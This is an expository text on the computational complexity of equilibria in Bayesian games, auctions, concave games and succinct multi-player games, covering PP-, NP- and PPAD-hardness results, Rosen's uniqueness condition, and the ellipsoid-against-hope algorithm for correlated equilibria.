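So far, the game's description has listed the probability of every combination of types. If thirty players each have two equally likely types, drawn independently, this list has about a billion entries, although thirty probabilities, one per player, contain the same information. With the shorter description, even computing one player's expected payoff can be hard.

Suppose one more player, Ola, chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2 and a bet that pays 1 if the other players' types satisfy a certain logical formula and 0 otherwise. The others have no decision to make. Ola should take the bet exactly when more than half of the billion combinations satisfy the formula. Checking this condition is the problem MAJSAT, the standard complete problem for the class PP. A problem in PP is to decide whether more than half of an exponentially large set of candidates pass a quick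 test, while a problem in NP is to decide whether at least one does. PP contains NP and is probably much larger. Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for PP would also give one for every problem of the form "is there a y such that for every z…?", with any fixed number of alternations.

We can make the existence of a pure equilibrium depend on the count by adding two players who each show one side of a coin if Ola takes the bet. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. A pure equilibrium therefore exists if Ola prefers the sure payoff, because the coins then do not matter, but not if she prefers the bet.

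Gottlob, Greco and Mancini (2007), in *Complexity of Pure Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, compared two input formats. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for Bayesian games in what they call Standard Normal Form. For games in the more succinct General Normal Form, the problem is PP-hard, and it is PP-complete if the numbers have fixed precision. They also identified restrictions on graphical games that make the problem tractable.

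Ola's problem is hard only when her two options have nearly equal payoffs. A thousand random draws of the other players' types will nearly always estimate her chance of winning to within 0.05, but no practical number of draws can show whether she wins in exactly half of the type combinations or in one more than half. A compressed prior therefore makes exact payoffs hard to compute, but randomised algorithms can still approximate them easily.

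### Second-price auctions for several items

Auctions, where bidders' values are often independent, are the best-known Bayesian games with compressed priors. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so bidding their true value is optimal whatever the others do. An equilibrium of a single second-price auction is therefore easy to compute.

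When several items are sold simultaneously in separate second-price auctions, a bidder who wants only one of them has a harder decision than in a single auction. Economists and computer scientists study this arrangement as a simple substitute for auctions in which people bid on bundles. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved in 2008 that, for a broad class of preferences, the equilibria of these simultaneous auctions achieve at least half of the greatest possible total value if nobody overbids. In 2014 Cai and Papadimitriou proved in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* that finding such an equilibrium is PP-hard.

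The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z". There is one item for each clause. Each variable becomes a bidder with two equally likely types, "true" and "false", who values an item at 1 if the type makes the item's clause true and at 0 otherwise. A bidder's value for several items is the sum of their individual values, so bidders can treat each auction separately and bid their true values.

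Another bidder, Pia, wants a single item, which is worth v to her, and has no use for a second one. An item costs her nothing if all three parts of its clause are false, which happens with probability 1/8, and otherwise it costs her about 1. She has two sensible strategies:

- **One high bid.** She bids v for a single item and always wins it. Her expected payoff is about v − 7/8.
- **Many low bids.** She bids a little on every item and wins only those that nobody else wants. She gets v if at least one clause is false, which means that the types fail to satisfy the formula.

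Cai and Papadimitriou set v = 7/4 − 1/2ⁿ for n variables. With three variables, v is 13/8 and the high bid is worth about 0.75. Each clause rules out one of the eight assignments, so a formula with three different clauses has five satisfying assignments, and the low bids are worth (3/8) · (13/8), or about 0.61. With four different clauses, four assignments remain and the low bids are worth about 0.81. The high bid is better exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

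The other bidders just bid their values, so Pia's problem involves almost no strategy. Even if she knows exactly how they will bid, finding a best reply is PP-hard, and so is checking whether a proposed bid is one. Bidders who happened to reach an equilibrium might therefore be unable to tell that they had.

The theorem assumes that types are independent, no bidder bids above their value, and Pia wins ties. A second version drops the assumption about ties but gives one type a more complicated valuation, in which an extra item adds less value to a larger bundle. When bids can be any real numbers, Cai and Papadimitriou knew of no proof that an exact equilibrium exists, so their result also covers approximate equilibria with exponentially small errors.

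With a constant error, Pia could estimate her payoffs by sampling, so this proof no longer works. Cai and Papadimitriou give another one, based on set cover. Each item now stands for a set and costs about 1, and one type values a bundle by how many elements its sets cover. The best bundle is a smallest collection of sets that covers everything, and even finding one close to the smallest size is NP-hard. Finding an approximate equilibrium is therefore NP-hard for some constant error below 0.001. The hard part is still finding a single bidder's best reply, but now because there are so many possible bundles. Checking an approximate equilibrium takes only random sampling, so this version is probably easier than the PP-hard one.

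### First-price auctions: easy payoffs

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Many online advertising exchanges, including Google's, sell space this way. Bidders have a reason to bid less than their value, by an amount that depends on how they expect their rivals to bid. A bidder with value v who bids b has an expected payoff of (v − b) times the probability of winning.

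With independent values and many rivals, this probability is a sum over exponentially many combinations of bids. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, compute it in polynomial time by adding the rivals one at a time. Let T(l, k) be the probability that, among the first l rivals, exactly k bid b and the rest bid less. If the next rival bids b with probability g and less than b with probability G, then

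T(l + 1, k + 1) = T(l, k) · g + T(l, k + 1) · G.

If k rivals tie with the bidder and the seller picks the winner at random, the bidder wins with probability 1/(k + 1). Multiplying each final T by the corresponding 1/(k + 1) and adding the results gives the bidder's overall probability of winning, and the computation takes about n² steps for n bidders. Bidders can therefore compute best replies quickly if the auction's description lists the permitted bids, so any remaining difficulty must come from strategic interaction.

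An equilibrium can still involve irrational numbers. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example in which three bidders have independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and can bid only 0 or 1/2. Suppose that each of them bids 0 when their value is below t. A bid of 0 wins with probability t²/3, because both rivals must also bid 0 and the three then tie. A bid of 1/2 wins with probability (1 + t + t²)/3. A bidder with value t must be indifferent, so

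t · t² = (t − 1/2)(1 + t + t²),

which simplifies to t² + t = 1. The solution is t = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for problems with such solutions. It contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. On an ordinary computer, solving a FIXP problem means finding numbers close to an exact solution. For equilibria, this is stricter than finding strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating.

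### First-price auctions: what bidders believe

How hard it is to find an equilibrium in a first-price auction depends mainly on the prior. The results below assume that bids come from a finite set, that nobody bids above their value and, except where noted, that the seller breaks ties uniformly at random. When values are continuous, the results concern pure equilibria in which higher values never lead to lower bids. Such equilibria exist if the values are independent.

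Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues began in 2021 with subjective priors, which let each bidder have their own beliefs about each rival. For independent, continuous values, they proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant error and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. Subjective beliefs make it easy to build circuits out of bidders, because a bidder who represents a gate can believe that everyone except the gate's inputs has value 0, and so respond only to those inputs. The researchers also found a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of bidders and bids with piecewise polynomial value distributions.

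If the values are discrete, a pure equilibrium may not exist. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) proved that with subjective priors, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for approximate equilibria with a small constant error. Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, again for some constant error. The reduction for mixed equilibria starts from the circuits of NOT, AND and PURIFY gates described in the previous section.

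These theorems leave open whether the difficulty comes from the auction or from the bidders' beliefs. Under subjective priors, two bidders can hold different beliefs about a third even if neither has private information that explains the difference. Harsanyi argued that players' beliefs should follow from a common prior and differ only because of what each player has learned. A common prior allows the bidders' values to be correlated.

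Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, proved the first hardness result for a common prior with ordinary tie-breaking. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard for discrete, correlated values, even with an inverse-polynomial error. Each draw from their prior gives positive values only to the few bidders who make up one gate. A bidder can be the output of one gate and an input to another, but should respond only to the gate whose output it is. The authors therefore arrange the gates in layers and make each layer much less likely than the one before it.

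Layers cannot handle the generalized circuits in PPAD-hardness proofs, because those circuits can contain cycles. Chen, Chen and colleagues solved this problem in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (October 2026). They begin with a simpler game in which every bidder has a fixed, known value and submits one bid, and a random draw then selects at most four bidders to compete. Two bidders represent each variable of the circuit. The first computes the variable's value, and the second passes a copy of it to the next gates. One group of auctions makes the second bidder imitate the first while leaving the first indifferent between bids. These auctions are much more likely than those that use the copy as an input, so that use hardly changes the copy.

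Chen and colleagues turn this game into an ordinary auction by representing each possible group of competitors as a combination of values, with value 0 for everyone outside the group. Bidders outside the group still bid 0, and could win if all the others did too. Chen and colleagues therefore raise the competitors' values and bids by one step and adjust the auction so that competitors rarely bid 0. This proves that finding a mixed equilibrium with a common, correlated prior is PPAD-complete for some constant error, even when the only permitted bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5. A 2025 lemma by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extends hardness for mixed equilibria with discrete values to pure equilibria with continuous values.

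In the standard model of auction theory, which has a common prior and independent values, all bidders face nearly the same set of rivals, so it is difficult to connect chosen bidders into a circuit. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, made the connections through the tie-breaking rule. The rule specifies each bidder's chance of winning a tie between any two or three bidders, and these chances act as the strengths of the connections. Every bidder has a value near 0 most of the time, so serious bids are rare and payoffs are almost linear in the rivals' bidding probabilities. Finding an approximate equilibrium of these auctions is PPAD-complete when the allowed error is inverse-polynomial.

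Real auctions are unlikely to use such a tie-breaking rule, and for uniform tie-breaking Chen and Peng found a polynomial-time approximation scheme. The error is the amount a bidder could gain by bidding differently, averaged over their values, and for any fixed error the running time is proportional to n⁴. So the remaining question for continuous, independent values is whether much smaller errors can also be achieved in polynomial time. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the complexity of the independent model as wide open.

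The problem becomes easier if all bidders' values also come from the same distribution. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, give polynomial-time algorithms for continuous distributions given in the input, and algorithms that need few queries when the distribution can only be queried. For discrete values, the 2024 paper gives an approximation scheme that finds an equilibrium in which all bidders use the same strategy.

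Polynomial-time approximation is also possible with some correlation between values. The 2025 paper gives two kinds of algorithm for symmetric bidders whose values are "affiliated", meaning that a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. The first replaces the list of permitted bids with a much shorter one and then solves a system of polynomial inequalities. The second allows any real number as a bid, uses a formula from economics to find an exact equilibrium, and then converts the result back to the permitted bids.

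Equilibria are sometimes harder to compute in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions. Advertisers who bid in many auctions on a fixed budget often multiply all their bids by one factor to avoid overspending, which is called pacing. The equilibrium factors for first-price auctions are unique, and a convex program finds them in polynomial time, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. For second-price auctions, Chen, Kroer and Kumar proved that finding any pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even when an inverse-polynomial error is allowed.

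## Nash equilibrium in convex games

A Bayesian game becomes a convex game when each player's strategy is expressed as action probabilities. In other convex games, players choose quantities, prices or budgets. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) sets out a general model and proves that every game in it has an equilibrium.

In Rosen's model, player i chooses a vector xᵢ, and the combination x of all the players' vectors must lie in a convex, compact set S. Player i's payoff uᵢ(x) is continuous in x and concave in xᵢ when the other vectors stay fixed. An equilibrium is a combination in S from which no player can gain by changing only their own vector while staying in S. Usually each player has a separate strategy set, but S can also express a shared limit, such as the capacity of a pipeline that two firms use.

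### The fixed-point argument

Let φ(x, y) be the sum over players of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ), the payoff player i would get by switching alone from xᵢ to yᵢ. Let F(x) be the set of y in S that maximise φ(x, y). If the players have separate strategy sets, F(x) contains exactly the combinations in which every player plays a best reply to x.

Kakutani's theorem of 1941 gives conditions under which some x belongs to its own set F(x). All of them hold here:

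- F(x) is never empty, because a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum.
- F(x) is convex, because φ is concave in y, so the midpoint of two maximisers is also a maximiser.
- F has a closed graph: if y₁, y₂, … are maximisers for x₁, x₂, … and the two sequences converge to y and x, then y is a maximiser for x. This follows from the continuity of the payoffs.

A point x in F(x) is an equilibrium. If player i could gain by switching to yᵢ, then replacing xᵢ with yᵢ would give a combination with a higher φ than x, so x would not be a maximiser. *Equilibrium points in n-person games* (Nash, 1950) used the same theorem for mixed strategies in finite games.

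The argument fails without concavity. In an example from a lecture by Daskalakis, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, two players each pick a number between −1 and 1, and player 2 pays player 1 the square of the difference. Player 1's best replies to 0 are −1 and 1, which do not form a convex set. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because player 2 always wants to match player 1, who then wants to move away. There is a mixed equilibrium, in which player 2 picks 0 and player 1 picks −1 or 1 with equal probability. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets guarantee a mixed equilibrium, but its support may be infinite, in which case an algorithm can't list it.

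### Two firms and a table of quantities

In the Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose they have no costs, each can produce between 0 and 1/2, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), which is a downward parabola in q₁ and therefore concave. It peaks at q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's profit peaks at q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

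Neither firm can gain by randomising. When q₂ = 1/3, firm 1 earns 1/12 by producing either 1/6 or 1/2, so a fair lottery between them also earns 1/12. Producing the average quantity, 1/3, earns 1/9. In any convex game, a player earns at least as much by playing the average of a lottery as by playing the lottery, because the player's payoff is concave in their own action. This is true even if the other players randomise, because an average of concave functions is concave.

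Replacing a player's mixed strategy with its mean can change the other players' payoffs if those payoffs are not linear in that player's choice. Averaging each strategy therefore does not always turn a mixed equilibrium into a pure one. This conversion is unnecessary because Rosen's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium when players may randomise. An algorithm therefore needs to output only one vector per player.

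To write the duopoly as a table, we could allow each firm 100 quantities: 0.005, 0.01 and so on up to 0.5. The table would have 10,000 cells. Since 1/3 is not on the list, it would have three pure equilibria instead of one. In one of them, both firms produce 0.335. In the other two, one firm produces 0.335 and the other produces 0.33.

If the firms compete in d markets, each has 100ᵈ strategies on this grid. With ten markets the table has 10⁴⁰ cells, while the profit formula is a sum of ten short terms. A limit on a firm's total output would link its decisions across the markets but would add only one inequality to the description.

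### What the algorithm receives

A convex game has infinitely many strategies, so an algorithm needs a finite description of its payoffs and strategy sets. A payoff can be given as an explicit polynomial, as in the duopoly, or as a circuit that computes both the payoff at any point and the direction in which it rises fastest. The description also includes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly payoffs can change.

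A list of linear inequalities is enough to specify a polytope. For other convex sets, a common choice is a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it is in the set or returns a hyperplane (a flat boundary) with the point on one side and the set on the other. For a disc of radius 1, the oracle computes the point's distance from the centre. If the distance exceeds 1, it returns a line that passes between the point and the disc, at a right angle to the segment from the point to the centre. A weak separation oracle may make small errors near the edge of the set.

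A separation oracle is enough to compute a best reply with the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible answers in an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the centre is outside the strategy set, the method uses the oracle's hyperplane to decide which half to discard. If the centre is inside, the method keeps the half in the direction of increasing payoff. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of steps is polynomial in the dimension and in the number of correct digits required.

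Exact equilibria can be irrational even when every number in the game's description is an integer. Curved payoffs and curved strategy sets can both cause this. For example, a single player who picks x between 0 and 2 and receives 6x − x³ does best at x = √2. A player who picks a point (x, y) in the unit disc and receives x + y does best at (1/√2, 1/√2). Computing an exact equilibrium of a convex game is in FIXP, the class of exact fixed-point problems. A separate proof shows that computing an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD.

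### PPAD-completeness

*The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) proved that finding an approximate equilibrium in Rosen's model is PPAD-complete. The input consists of a circuit for each player's payoff, a separation oracle for S, a Lipschitz constant and two tolerances, ε and η. The task is to find a combination of strategies, within distance η of S, from which no player can gain more than ε by a move that ends at least η inside S. The margin η accounts for the errors of a weak oracle. It can be exponentially small, or zero if the oracle is exact.

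A PPAD problem must have a solution for every input, but nobody can check a circuit for concavity at infinitely many points. Valid solutions therefore also include evidence that the input violates the problem's assumptions, such as two choices whose average gives a player a lower payoff than the average of their two payoffs.

To prove membership in PPAD, Papadimitriou and colleagues needed a version of Kakutani's theorem that a computer can use. A version from 1994 required a list of the corners of each set F(x), so it can't be used for general convex games. Their version instead uses a separation oracle for F(x) and requires that F(x) change gradually as x changes.

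A player's best reply can change abruptly. If player 1 picks x between −1 and 1 and receives xy, where y is player 2's choice, the best reply jumps from −1 to 1 as y increases past 0. Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid these jumps by subtracting a small penalty from the payoffs. With a penalty of γx², the best reply is y/(2γ), cut off at −1 and 1, which is continuous in y. The penalty lowers the payoff by at most γ, so an approximate equilibrium of the altered game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original. They also let F(x) include all nearly optimal choices, so that it has enough volume for the ellipsoid method to find a point in it.

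The proof then divides the space into tiny simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and colours each corner x according to the direction from x to the nearest point of F(x). Sperner's lemma guarantees a simplex whose corners include every colour. Each corner x of that simplex is close to F(x), so it is an approximate equilibrium. Finding such a simplex is an End-of-Line problem.

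The problem is PPAD-hard because convex games include ordinary games with mixed strategies. Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that it is also PPAD-hard for a much simpler kind of game, in which two players each choose a point in a box. The payoffs are polynomials of constant degree and are strongly concave, meaning they curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each player then has exactly one best reply to any choice by the other, so the difficulty does not come from ties or jumps. The proof represents a generalized circuit as a game. One player does best by copying the other's point, and the other does best by applying the circuit's gates to that copy.

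This theorem holds for a constant ε, but its payoffs are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They include a sum of squared differences with one term for each of the n coordinates, so their range grows with n, and scaling them reduces the error to order 1/n. Rubinstein proved that approximate fixed points are PPAD-hard to find at constant accuracy even when the error is averaged over the coordinates, a result that Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues use. Rubinstein's theorem gives a stronger hardness result for games, because the payoffs in the corresponding copying game have a fixed range. Approximate equilibria of two-player convex games are therefore PPAD-hard to find at a constant error when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, at least when circuits compute the payoffs.

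Computing a Nash equilibrium is therefore in the same complexity class for games with infinite strategy sets as for games given by payoff tables. The proof of membership does not list strategies; it requires only that nearly best replies can be computed and that they change gradually. At constant error, however, two-player convex games appear harder than two-player games given by tables, which small-support search solves in quasi-polynomial time. When the strategies are points on a grid in d dimensions, the number of strategy lists this search must try grows exponentially with d.

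A lower bound also holds without any unproved assumption. Any algorithm that can only evaluate the function, even a randomised one, needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension to find an approximate fixed point. This bound extends to Nash equilibrium through the copying game, since each payoff evaluation requires at most one evaluation of the function.

### Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium

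Some convex games are much easier. Let g(x) be the vector that lists, for every player, the gradient of that player's payoff with respect to their own choice. It shows the direction in which each player would like to move. In the duopoly,

g(q) = (1 − 2q₁ − q₂, 1 − q₁ − 2q₂).

Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, requires that for any two different combinations x and y,

(x − y) · (g(x) − g(y)) < 0.

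With one player, this condition means that the payoff is strictly concave, since its slope falls as the choice increases. In Rosen's general version, each player's part of g can have its own positive weight.

If the players have separate strategy sets, a game that meets this condition has only one equilibrium. Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. At x, no player gains by moving towards their part of y, so g(x) · (y − x) ≤ 0. Likewise, g(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (x − y) · (g(x) − g(y)) ≥ 0, which contradicts the condition.

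To check the duopoly, let a and b be the differences between the two combinations in q₁ and q₂. The product is

a(−2a − b) + b(−a − 2b) = −(a² + b² + (a + b)²),

which is negative unless a and b are both 0. One can also use Rosen's matrix test. Let G be the matrix of the derivatives of g. If G + Gᵀ is negative definite everywhere, the condition holds. For the duopoly, G has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), and G + Gᵀ has eigenvalues −2 and −6, so the game passes. With d markets, the product is a sum of d such expressions, one per market, so it is still negative. Limits on each firm's total output do not matter, because the condition concerns only the payoffs.

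Rosen also studied players who continuously adjust their choices in the direction of their own gradients, and proved that they approach the equilibrium under such a condition. In the duopoly, as long as the quantities stay away from their limits, the difference between the firms' outputs shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ and their total output approaches 2/3.

Equilibria may not be unique when players share a limit. Suppose both firms use a pipeline with a total capacity of 1/2. Every way of dividing the full capacity is an equilibrium, because neither firm wants to produce less and neither can produce more while the other's output stays fixed. With shared limits, Rosen's uniqueness result applies only to "normalised" equilibria, in which the players' marginal gains from relaxing the limit are in proportions fixed by a choice of weights. With equal weights, the only normalised equilibrium in this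 example gives each firm 1/4.

Other games have a unique equilibrium without meeting Rosen's condition. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan give a broader condition in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* and apply it to the Kelly mechanism, in which network users bid for capacity and receive shares in proportion to their bids.

### Monotone games

A game is monotone if the inner product (x − y) · (g(x) − g(y)) is never positive. Two-player zero-sum polytope games are monotone because this inner product is always 0, and the duopoly is monotone too. Monotone games can have several equilibria. A game in which two players each choose a number and both receive the product of the numbers is not monotone, because the inner product is positive whenever both numbers increase together. If the numbers range from −1 to 1, this game has equilibria at (−1, −1),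 (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Finding an equilibrium of a monotone game is an example of a variational inequality. With F(x) = −g(x), and separate strategy sets whose product is X, the task is to find x in X such that

F(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X.

This inequality means that no player's payoff initially rises as they move in any permitted direction. Because payoffs are concave, the payoff cannot rise farther along that direction either, so the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. If the inequality holds with −ε in place of 0, no player can gain more than ε.

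Even in a monotone game, simple gradient steps can fail to converge. Suppose player 1 receives xy and player 2 receives −xy, so that the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players simultaneously take gradient steps of size 1/2, each round multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by about 1.12 until they reach the edge of their strategy sets. Korpelevich's extra-gradient method of 1976 corrects this. The players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the new point, and then use those gradients to step from their original point. In this example, with the same step size, each round multiplies the distance by about 0.90.

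The extra-gradient method converges in every monotone game, but the number of steps it needs to reach error ε in general grows polynomially with 1/ε. This is fast enough for inverse-polynomial errors but not for exponentially small ones. Versions of the ellipsoid method can handle both, because they run in time polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε). Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues extend this running time to a larger class of games in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025).

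The Minty condition requires a point x such that F(x′) · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X. In other words, the players' combined gradient does not point away from x at any strategy profile. Every equilibrium of a monotone game has this property, and some non-monotone games also have such a point.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the Minty points, and tests whether its centre is an approximate equilibrium. If not, it uses the gradient at the centre to decide which half of the ellipsoid to discard. But there may be only one Minty point, and since a single point has no volume, the ellipsoid could keep shrinking around it without the centre ever passing the test. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues therefore take a small gradient step from the centre and use the gradient at the new point to make the cut. This keeps every Minty point a minimum distance from the cut. The ellipsoid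 then cannot become too small, so the algorithm must find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

For smooth payoffs, this also settles the complexity of Rosen's special case when the players' weights are known and their strategy sets are separate, because multiplying each payoff by its player's weight makes the game monotone without changing its equilibria. In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues listed the complexity of Rosen's special case as an open problem and suspected that finding an equilibrium there might belong to CLS, a subclass of PPAD that includes the search for points where gradient descent stops.

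Deciding whether a game satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast general test. But the algorithm can be used without one. For two-player convex games with smooth payoffs, a modified version always finds, in polynomial time, either an approximate Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium in which any player who opted out would lose at least an amount of order ε⁶. Chicken has an equilibrium of the second kind. If a fair coin decides which driver swerves, each expects a payoff of 2 by obeying, but only 1.5 by opting out and always swerving or always racing on.

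## Correlated equilibrium in games with many players and few strategies

Suppose roads connect twenty towns like the edges of a dodecahedron, so that each town has three neighbours. Each town decides whether to build a swimming pool, and its payoff depends on its own decision and those of its neighbours. This is a graphical game. Each town's payoffs fit in a table of 2⁴ = 16 numbers, so 320 numbers describe the whole game. The normal form has 2²⁰ cells with twenty payoffs in each, or about 21 million numbers.

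In a correlated equilibrium, no town gains by building when the mediator recommends against it, or by not building when the mediator recommends it. This gives two incentive inequalities per town. With 20 towns, the linear program for correlated equilibrium has about a million (2²⁰) unknowns but only 40 incentive inequalities. With 200 towns, it would have 2²⁰⁰ unknowns and 400 incentive inequalities.

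Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for graphical games, even when each player has only three neighbours. *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a correlated equilibrium. The algorithm, called "ellipsoid against hope", takes advantage of the small number of inequalities.

### What the algorithm needs

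The algorithm works for succinct games that meet two conditions:

- **Polynomial type.** The number of players and the number of pure strategies per player are polynomial in the length of the game's description. With n players and m strategies each, there are n·m·(m − 1) incentive inequalities, so their number is polynomial too.
- **The polynomial expectation property.** When the players randomise independently, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute each player's expected payoff from the description and the players' mixed strategies.

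The second condition holds in the example because a town's expected payoff is a sum over the 16 combinations of its own choice and its neighbours' choices. In a polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs from its separate two-player games. In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it. The method that computes a bidder's chances in a first-price auction also computes the probability that a given number of players use a road.

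Some games of polynomial type probably lack the expectation property. Suppose each of 100 players picks one bit and a circuit computes the payoffs. If everyone picks by tossing a fair coin, computing a player's expected payoff can amount to counting the inputs for which a circuit outputs 1, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether another kind of fast algorithm exists for such games.

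They also suggested a polymatrix game in which players receive the highest of their separate payoffs instead of the sum, as an artificial case that seemed out of reach. Dai (2025), in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*, showed that it is not. For each of a player's actions, Dai's algorithm sorts the payoffs that the opponents' actions could give, from highest to lowest. A payoff is the highest if one opponent chooses the action that gives it and all the others choose actions that give less. These choices are independent, so the algorithm multiplies their probabilities.

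### Weights on deviations

The first step is to rewrite the linear program so that it maximises the sum of the probabilities p(s) instead of requiring them to add up to 1. Setting every p(s) to 0 satisfies the incentive inequalities. Any other solution still satisfies them when multiplied by an arbitrarily large factor, and dividing it by its sum gives a correlated equilibrium. The program is therefore unbounded if the game has a correlated equilibrium, and has a maximum of 0 if it does not.

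By duality, the program is unbounded exactly when its dual has no solution. The dual has one unknown for each incentive inequality, a weight yᵢ(j, k) ≥ 0 for player i's deviation from strategy j to strategy k. It has one inequality for each cell s:

Σ yᵢ(sᵢ, k) · (uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)) ≥ 1, summing over the players i and their other strategies k.

The bracket is what player i would gain by switching from sᵢ to k. A solution to the dual is therefore a set of weights for which the weighted gains from deviating add up to at least 1 in every cell. In the game with twenty towns, the dual has 40 unknowns and about a million inequalities.

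The game of Chicken shows why no weights can do this. Suppose each driver's deviation from swerving to racing on has weight 1, and the deviation from racing on to swerving has weight 3.

| Cell | Weighted gains from deviating |
|---|---|
| Both swerve | 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2 |
| One swerves, the other races on | 1 · (−1) + 3 · (−1) = −4 |
| Both race on | 3 · 1 + 3 · 1 = 6 |

If each driver independently swerves with probability 3/4, the three rows have probabilities 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16, and the weighted gains average (18 − 24 + 6)/16 = 0. The average would be at least 1 if every cell were, so the weights must give less than 1 in some cell. Here that happens when exactly one driver swerves.

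The probability 3/4 comes from a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each player has a separate chain, whose states are the player's strategies and which jumps from j to k with probability proportional to yᵢ(j, k). Every such chain has a stationary distribution, which the jumps leave unchanged. In Chicken, this distribution gives swerving probability 3/4 and racing on probability 1/4, because the jumps in the two directions then balance.

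The same calculation works in every game. Suppose all the players draw strategies independently from their stationary distributions, and then one player's strategy jumps. Its distribution is the same after the jump as before, and the other players' strategies are independent of it, so the player's average gain from the jump is 0. The average of the weighted gains for all players is therefore also 0. We can therefore prove any proposed weights wrong with a product distribution, meaning one in which players randomise independently.

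In 1989, Hart and Schmeidler used this idea to prove, without a fixed-point theorem, that correlated equilibria exist. A Nash equilibrium is a single product distribution for which the average is at most 0 for every choice of weights. The proof does not produce one, because each choice of weights can have a different product distribution.

### Ellipsoid against hope

To turn this proof into an algorithm, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the ellipsoid method on the dual. At each step, the method needs only one valid inequality that the centre of the current ellipsoid violates. For the twenty towns, the algorithm works as follows:

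1. Start with a large ball in 40 dimensions and take its centre as the proposed weights. If a weight is negative, cut the ball there.
2. Otherwise, find the stationary distributions of the twenty Markov chains, each of which has two states.
3. Average the million inequalities, using the probabilities of the resulting product distribution. This gives one inequality with 40 coefficients. Any solution of the dual would satisfy it, but the centre does not, because there the left-hand side is 0.
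4. Cut the ball with the new inequality, and repeat from the centre of the next ellipsoid until the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution.

Step 3 relies on the polynomial expectation property. The coefficient for town i's deviation from j to k is the probability that i chooses j, multiplied by the difference between i's expected payoffs from k and from j. The algorithm can therefore compute all 40 coefficients without visiting the million cells.

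The name reflects that the search cannot succeed, since the dual has no solution. The useful output is the list of product distributions that the algorithm collects along the way. If the averaged inequalities from these distributions already contradict one another, then by duality some mixture of the distributions satisfies all 40 incentive inequalities. A second linear program, with one unknown for each distribution on the list, finds the mixture.

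The output is a polynomial number of product distributions and a probability for each. In the example, each product distribution is a list of twenty numbers, although it may give positive probability to all million cells. The mediator picks a product distribution according to these probabilities and then draws each town's recommendation from it independently.

### The numerical flaw

*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) gives a game with three players and two strategies per player on which the algorithm can fail. Each player picks 0 or 1. Each then receives the sum of the three numbers, or nothing if all three pick 1.

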